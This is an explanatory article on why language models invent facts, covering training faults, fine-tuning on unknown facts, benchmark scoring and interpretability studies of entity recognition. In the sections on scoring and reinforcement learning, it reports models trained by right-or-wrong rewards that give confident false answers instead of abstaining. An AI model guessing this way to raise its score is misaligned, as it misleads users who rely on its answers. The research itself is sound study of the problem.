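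*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that training can damage knowledge while appearing to succeed. It describes a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters that was trained further, through a small set of added parameters, on the same documents for 100 epochs. The model's predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed. Recall of facts about rare subjects hardly improved at any point, even when the documents came from the model's own pretraining data. Pretraining uses far more varied text and repeats it much less, so the collapse may not happen there.

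Pretraining can also make a model worse. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy in their smaller Pythia models fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps at every size except 410 million parameters, and most sharply in the smallest models. They connect this with earlier research that attributes such declines to a problem related to the softmax bottleneck. Architecture does seem to interfere with training here, but in models that are too small.

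## Faults in the training run: loss spikes, rounding and hardware errors

Training a large language model can use thousands of chips for months, and parts of the process sometimes fail. Some faults, such as loss spikes and chip failures, become more common as models and the computer clusters that train them grow, so large models are prone to training errors in this literal sense. But most recorded faults either delay training or damage the model so badly that developers notice, and there seems to be no study that links one to invented facts.

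### How a loss spike arises

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines a loss spike as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery for some time. Other researchers also use the term for brief jumps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, but wide ones can push benchmark scores close to random guessing.

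A spike can result from steps that are too large. At each step, the training program moves the parameters down the slope of the loss, by a distance that depends on the learning rate, η. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a parameter at distance x from the bottom moves to

new x = (1 − ηλ) × x

If ηλ, the learning rate times the curvature, is between 0 and 2, each step moves the parameter closer to the bottom. If ηλ is greater than 2, the parameter overshoots and lands higher up the opposite side. With a learning rate of 1 and a curvature of 3, for example, its distance from the bottom doubles at every step and the loss quadruples.

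In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, so the bouncing can stop by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-parameter model in which the product of the parameters has to match a target. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle in a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11.

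Developers train most large language models with a version of Adam, a method that divides each parameter's gradient (the slope of the loss for that parameter) by a running average of its recent size. If this average lags behind a sudden change in the gradient, the training steps can be too large until it catches up. *COPUS* (2026) describes loss spikes of this kind after increases in batch size, and all the spikes passed within a few steps. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which averaging over a shorter period removed the spikes. It is still an open question whether the spikes in the largest runs have the same cause.

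### Spikes in large training runs

The table compares four large runs. The PaLM figures come from *COPUS*, which summarises the original paper by Google's researchers.

| Model | Parameters | Problems on record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | Repeated loss divergences; at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures | Restart from an earlier checkpoint, with a lower learning rate after a divergence |
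| BLOOM | 176 billion | One loss spike; one or two GPU failures a week | Less intervention than in comparable projects |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 375 billion | Many spikes; 40 rollbacks past the latest checkpoint | Resume from the latest checkpoint, or from an earlier one if that fails |
| PaLM | 540 billion | About 20 loss spikes | Go back about 100 steps and skip the data that set off the spike |

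OPT-175B and BLOOM are almost the same size, but OPT-175B had a more troubled training run, so size alone does not determine how smoothly a run goes. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, found that parts of the Pile, a text collection, made loss spikes more likely even at 1.3 billion parameters, and they left those parts out. They still had to make many changes during the large run. An engineer's notes on its logbook, *OPT-175B*, estimate that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. *BLOOM* (2022), by contrast, describes a single spike from which the model quickly recovered.

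*K2-Horizon* (2026) is the most detailed recent record. Near step 199,555, the flagship model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A loss of 18 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of one in 66 million, far worse than picking at random from the vocabulary. Later, the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times and got past the trouble only after going back a further 500 steps.

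When developers return to a checkpoint from before a spike, they discard the damaged parameters. In the first phase of training the K2-Horizon flagship, 69% of the unstable episodes happened on branches that its developers later discarded, compared with 35% in the second phase. The other episodes remained part of the finished model's training history, although many spikes are brief and harmless. Skipping data has a small drawback, since the model may miss a fact that appears nowhere else. *Every FLOP Counts* reports avoiding this by skipping the update and putting the text back into later batches.

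### Why larger models are less stable

Wortsman and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes at different learning rates to find out why large runs fail with settings that work for small ones. They studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes. One cause lies in attention, where the model compares a list of numbers at one position, the query q, with a list at another, the key k. The score is

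score = (q · k) / √d

where d is the length of each list. If training doubles the size of both the queries and the keys, the score quadruples. Very large scores make attention give all its weight to a single position, and training can then fail.

Every model in these experiments with a score above about 10,000 diverged. The researchers used the scores of smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it diverged. Without a remedy, larger models failed at lower learning rates, and adding depth made models more sensitive to the learning rate than adding width did.

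But small models also failed in this way if the learning rate was high enough. Larger models fail at lower learning rates. A simple change to the architecture, called qk-layernorm, helps a great deal. It rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them, and it allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3.

A different instability affects the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities. These can drift towards very negative values late in training, as Wortsman and colleagues saw in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The remedy, known as z-loss, adds a small penalty to the training loss:

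penalty = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Z is the total by which softmax divides, and the penalty is lowest when Z is close to 1. Developers also use warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. Larger models remained more sensitive to the learning rate even with qk-layernorm. They are therefore harder to train stably, though developers can often compensate.

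### What rounding does to updates

Developers usually do much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit numbers and are faster to compute with. Zhang and colleagues stored OPT-175B's parameters in a 16-bit format called FP16. The smallest positive number FP16 can represent is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero and produces no correction.

Loss scaling keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero in FP16. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor before it computes the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. With a factor of 65,536, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 0.0007, which FP16 can represent. If the scaled gradients exceed the format's maximum, the program lowers the factor. During OPT-175B's loss divergences, the factor tended to collapse towards zero, so Zhang and colleagues chose restart points where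 it was still at least 1.

Rounding can also erase an update that is much smaller than the parameter it changes. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it at 1. Developers commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters and add the updates to that.

Lost updates could in principle hurt rare facts most, because the model has few chances to learn them. But the overall effect seems modest, since Morris and colleagues' models stored little more information with 32-bit parameters than with 16-bit ones.

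### Chips that fail or return wrong numbers

Hardware failures are routine in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems account for about 78% of the unexpected ones. The run used 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours.

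Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each recovery took 10 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. They propose restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others keep training, which raises the figure to 80%. These interruptions waste computing time, but stopping and resuming from a good checkpoint does not teach the model anything false.

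Silent data corruption is potentially worse for the model, because a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to numerical problems or silent corruption on seven machines. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

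To measure the effect on training, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their software made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the hardware. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the values from the attention computation were wrong, some by a factor of hundreds. Yet at any single step, the error in the gradients was at most 5.1% of their true size.

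When the researchers let these errors build up during pretraining, the loss stayed practically the same as on the healthy machine, but the parameters drifted from those of the model trained there. Developers who watch only the loss could therefore miss the fault. The drift doesn't necessarily make a model worse, since training can reach many equally good sets of parameters.

Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. On the reading test CosmosQA, most models from faulty machines scored about 90%, like the model from a healthy machine, and disagreed with it on at most 6.2% of the questions. Changing the order of the training examples on a healthy machine altered 6.7% of the answers. Loss spiked on three faulty machines. Two of those models recovered, but the third model's spike came near the end of training, and it scored zero. Guessing among the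 four options would score about 25%, so this model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

The pretraining runs were short, and each used a single machine, so they may have missed rarer damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that, in simulations with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, corruption could cause brief spikes and lasting parameter changes. Recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update largely prevented the harm. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in computing queries and keys were especially likely to have lasting effects. The paper's protections kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

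### Could a training fault make a model invent facts?

The nearest evidence comes from models that had already finished training. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the parameters of models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models then attempted competition mathematics problems or wrote code. When few bits were flipped, the faulty answers were mostly fluent but contained contradictions or bad reasoning. With more flipped bits, mathematical answers switched language or stopped early, and eventually became gibberish. Faulty code went almost directly from bad logic to gibberish.

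Wen and colleagues call all these failures hallucinations, although gibberish and unfinished answers are not plausible falsehoods, and only the fluent errors come close. The tasks did not test recall of facts such as birthdays. Models also make logical mistakes when their hardware works perfectly, and the breakdown of errors by type does not show how many extra mistakes the flipped bits caused. At the highest error rate that Wen and colleagues give for error-corrected memory in data centres, only about one of the 128 billion bits in a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would be wrong.

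There is only speculation about whether faults during training cause hallucination. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) suggests that OPT's hardware failures and loss divergences could partly explain its erratic behaviour on some benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that three of the tests are small, with only 56, 104 and 277 questions. GPT-3 was also erratic on those three. Despite its troubled training, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks when neither model received examples, though it did worse on three. None of these comparisons measured how often the models invented facts.

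Hallucination does not require a training fault. Miao and Kearns's bigram models hallucinated, although such models can be built by counting word pairs and have no gradients that could explode or be rounded to zero. Any explanation based on a fault would also have to account for DeepSeek-V3 inventing birthdays while still writing good English. Mild damage might erase weakly stored facts before it affects grammar, so a fault could still add to the problem. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same invented biographies, corrupting some of the calculations for one copy, and comparing their false answers.

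### Undertrained tokens

Some tokens cause strange behaviour because they rarely appear in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, before they train the model, and sometimes on different text. A username that appears often on a web forum can therefore get its own token but be almost absent from the training data. The numbers that represent this token stay close to their random starting values, so a prompt containing it gives the model nearly meaningless input. A model asked to repeat the username may produce a different word or something incoherent. One such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", inspired the title of *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a paper on detecting undertrained tokens automatically.

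This training defect visibly affects the output, but it comes from a mismatch between the tokeniser and the training text, not from a fault in carrying out the run. It would occur even with perfect hardware and a smooth loss curve. Like many invented facts, the odd output results from too few examples, but it appears only when a prompt contains one of these tokens. Most questions about people and events don't contain any.

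### Errors introduced after training

A well-trained model can also give bad answers because of the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

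The third bug could directly turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it sometimes made Claude's software discard the most probable token before choosing the next one. Engineers had earlier traced a similar problem to rounding. Some parts of the program used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. When the engineers replaced their temporary fix in August, they exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the top tokens. If the discarded token were the correct month of someone's birthday, the model would output something else even though it had stored the right date.

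Anthropic does not report how many false statements resulted. Its usual evaluations failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The engineers fixed the bugs in the serving software without retraining the models.

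## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

Post-training can reduce fabrication or add to it, depending on the examples and rewards used. The lower bound on hallucination applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, so a post-trained model can fall below it by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, that have made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But some ordinary post-training steps can teach a model to guess.

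### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Developers usually fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models, and some of these answers contain facts that the base model never learned. Researchers have long suspected that such examples teach a model to make claims it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using short factual questions.

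They first had to find out what the model already knew, so they asked it each question in ten prompts, each with a different random set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | How the base model answered | Share of questions | Example |
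|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, then tested them on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned every example,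 and the unknown ones had clearly done harm. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is a percentage, and K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured accuracy of such a model fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

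Much of the drop in accuracy was on facts the model already knew. When the fine-tuning set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the set. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that the set did not contain.

Gekhman and colleagues describe the damage as a form of overfitting, which gives some support to the surveys that list overfitting as a cause of hallucination. However, this overfitting occurs during fine-tuning, and developers can largely avoid it by stopping early or removing the unknown examples. The experiment used only one model, and it counted every wrong answer as a hallucination because the model had not been trained to abstain.

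The researchers also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over the whole test, it got 36% right and 22% wrong and abstained on 41%, while the model trained on the real answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. Whether the model learned to guess or to abstain therefore depended on the answers paired with the unknown examples.

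### Why new facts damage old ones

The effect also appears in newer models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. The larger models behaved similarly. Gekhman worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

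The researchers considered three explanations. The model might be running out of capacity, learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, or overwriting similar old facts with the new ones. Gekhman and colleagues had favoured the second because the damage spread to unrelated types of question.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about subjects that had either name-like labels, such as the city-sounding "Bergadena", or random codes. Models forgot more as the number of facts about name-like subjects grew, and a model that had learned that Bergadena is in Greece could start to misplace real cities such as Milan. Facts about subjects with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them.

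This is strong evidence against a shortage of capacity. At about 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store roughly 3 billion bits, so a few thousand new facts should hardly matter. It is weaker evidence against a general habit of guessing, because a model might learn to guess only about subjects that look like random codes, which would leave its answers about real cities unaffected. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

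Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy of it, and then continued training with an extra term in the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × difference from the frozen copy

The second term penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of the copy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as before. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned hardly any new ones. Updating only the MLP layers caused as much forgetting as updating everything.

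The damage was smaller with more typical training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, the smallest model's accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore make a model lose some facts, but these experiments do not suggest that it causes most factual errors.

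### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning explains how a model can lose facts, but not why developers would keep a model that guesses when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute that choice to how developers score their models.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Since p is always above zero, abstaining is never the best choice.

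Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if this expression is positive. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for guessing is zero. A penalty of 1 point raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns none, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Several national examinations penalize wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

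In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so an invented answer could still score higher than abstaining.

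For example, the PaLM 2-S model that learned to say "I don't know" made far fewer errors than the model trained on the real answers, but it would rank lower on a test scored on accuracy alone, with 36% against 43%. A penalty of only 0.2 points per error would put it ahead.

### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026, they tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also applied a method for reducing hallucination in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

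In each table cell, the first figure is the average score without this consistency check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty of 1 | Told to guess, no penalty | Penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
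| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question stated no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy but greatly reduced errors. The share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) fell from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of these models' wrong answers.

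With an open rubric, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty tested, including zero. Replacing some answers with abstentions can never raise accuracy, so the losses in the first column were inevitable. Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure for the test without a penalty. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gains in the third column come from a different method.

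The effect of stating the penalty is more informative because it involved no such change. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, stating the penalty in the question raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Evidently, these models could use some information about their own uncertainty when the penalty was stated.

The models were still overconfident, as their negative scores at higher penalties show. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

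A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how much instructions matter. Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini the same questions, first without a rule and then with an instruction to make their best guess. The resulting percentages differ somewhat from those OpenAI published for these models, possibly because of different settings.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
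|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction about guessing, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many false answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini and made about as many errors. GPT-5-mini's overall error rate almost quadrupled, although the instruction didn't change its size or parameters.

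GPT-5-mini had also chosen fairly well when to abstain. The instruction made it answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points, so it would have been wrong on roughly nine in ten of the questions it had declined.

### Reinforcement learning that discourages abstention

These experiments used finished models, so they cannot show that a scoring rule affects what a model learns. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by using such a rule as the training reward. They trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing.

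After training, the models almost stopped refusing to answer. Their refusal rates on three sets of unanswerable questions were between 0% and 16%, and most were at or below 2%. Shi and colleagues report that training could reduce a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. In one example, the task was to identify a number erased from a list, but the problem didn't include the information needed to do so. The trained model assumed a length for the list and confidently calculated an answer.

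They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the point. Three of the four models learned to refuse 70% to 99% of unanswerable questions. The questions included factual ones, such as where all aliens are located, even though the added training problems were all mathematical. The two training runs differed only in this tenth of the data, so the result is good evidence that rewards can cause or suppress guessing.

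The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused at most 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. It was the smallest of the four but also the only one specialised in mathematics, so its size may not be why it refused so few.

Training models to refuse unsolvable problems also made them less accurate on some solvable ones. Accuracy on two standard mathematics tests changed by at most 5 points, but it fell by 3 to 10 points on a harder set of 40 competition problems. Faulty training data may explain some of this drop. Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rewrite solvable problems to make them unsolvable, and a manual check found that it succeeded only 87% of the time. Some of the remaining problems probably trained the models to refuse questions they could have answered.

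The revised reward also leaves much of the original incentive to guess in place. A model that refuses a solvable problem still earns nothing, even if it has no idea how to solve it, so guessing remains the best choice when it is certain that an answer exists. The reward therefore teaches a model to recognise questions that nobody could answer, but not to abstain on a question such as Kalai's birthday, which has a definite answer that the model does not know.

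### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also worsen a model's calibration, as OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 showed. A right-or-wrong reward could produce this effect. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and the model's information makes A right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the model picks A with probability q, its expected reward is

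0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining would be lowest at q = 0.6, which matches the model's information. The model has no more information than before, but its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. GPT-4's training relied partly on human preferences, so this effect may not be the main reason for its loss of calibration.

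Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI evaluations in which later models trained to reason through reinforcement learning had higher hallucination rates than other models. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the models can also differ in data and other training. A newer reasoning model can abstain much more than an older one, as GPT-5-mini does.

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One way is to subtract a penalty known as the Brier score:

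penalty = (c − y)²

Here c is the model's stated confidence, and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is 30%, the average penalty is 0.70 for claiming certainty and 0.21 for stating 30%, which is the lowest possible, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. Among research on ways to express degrees of confidence, Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models to reason about their uncertainty.

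Accurate confidence alone does not stop a model from making things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question falsely, attach a confidence of 0% to each answer, and have no calibration error. A reader who ignored the confidence figures would still be misled.

### How much leaderboards explain

Shi and colleagues' experiment shows that a reward for accuracy alone can teach a model not to abstain. Kalai and colleagues claim more broadly that public leaderboards lead developers to choose data, training methods and models that favour guessing. They support this with their review of benchmarks and examples of developers publishing results on them. The argument is plausible, but they did not train any models or compare developers who use different scoring rules.

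Some of their own results suggest that leaderboards are only part of the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions gave it a lower SimpleQA accuracy than o4-mini, so a developer can accept a lower score. The four leading models also answered too often even when told that wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, whereas a model that responded perfectly to incentives would have abstained more. These models either misjudged their chance of being right or kept a habit of answering that they learned in training. A new scoring rule would help only if developers also trained their models to follow it.

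Another explanation, which does not depend on leaderboards, is the fine-tuning data. If every example contains a confident answer, a model gets no practice in abstaining. Gekhman and colleagues provided that practice by relabelling examples, without changing any benchmark. Shi and colleagues also mention preference training that favours fluent answers over accurate ones. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang are current or former OpenAI employees. In their account, much of the responsibility lies with benchmarks that the whole field uses, although developers decide what to reward in training.

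Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess. If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a model that searches the web and finds nothing still scores higher on average by guessing. Open rubrics would not settle how a chatbot should behave in ordinary use either, because people rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty above zero. The exact penalty hardly matters for a question about someone's birthday, because a random date is right one time in 365 and any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes "I don't know" the better reply.

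## Evidence from inside the network

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have found such signals in the numbers that pass between a model's layers. One signal helps determine whether a chatbot answers or declines, and a familiar name can trigger it even when the model lacks the fact.

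### How researchers read a network

A neuron in a transformer is one of the values that an MLP layer computes on the way to its output. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers at one position in the text. The pattern might grow stronger, for example, whenever a famous name appears. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few such patterns, chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

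x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction in the current text, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given text.

A direction that is strong before wrong answers may be only a symptom. To find out whether it affects the answer, researchers change it while the model is running, usually by adding a multiple of the direction:

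new x = x + α × d

They then let the remaining layers finish and see what the model writes. Without such an intervention, the evidence is only a correlation.

### A default refusal and what switches it off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, answers a question. They built a stand-in for the model that replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret. They used it to graph how the features influenced one another and the output, then tested the graphs by changing features in the original model.

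One test used Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", the kind of response that pretraining rewards. When a user asked about his sport in a chat, the model output an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him, a kind of response it learned in fine-tuning.

The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The word "sport" also activates features that favour naming a sport, but for Batkin they are too weak to prevent the apology.

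If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers also found a naturally occurring error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan. No "known answer" features were active for Batson. The familiarity of Karpathy's name apparently led the model to respond as if it could name one of his papers.

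| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
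| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

Four of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but the third doesn't, and the researchers generally had to strengthen features far above their normal level to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows that this kind of error exists, but not how common it is.

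The same mechanism could explain the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 invented for Kalai, because his name appears on many papers but his birthday may not be in the training data. However, the experiments did not include DeepSeek.

### Recognising names in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and reproduced the results in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active for one group than the other.

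The best directions worked for all four entity types. The one for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", slightly altered versions of famous names. In the smaller Gemma model, the separation between known and unknown entities peaked around the ninth layer.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction raised its refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing that direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in the Claude experiments, the interventions were strong, with the added pattern about twice as large as the list of numbers it modified.

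The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. Some attention heads normally copy facts about an entity from the position of its name to the position where the model writes its answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the direction, these heads gave less weight to the name, even for famous entities.

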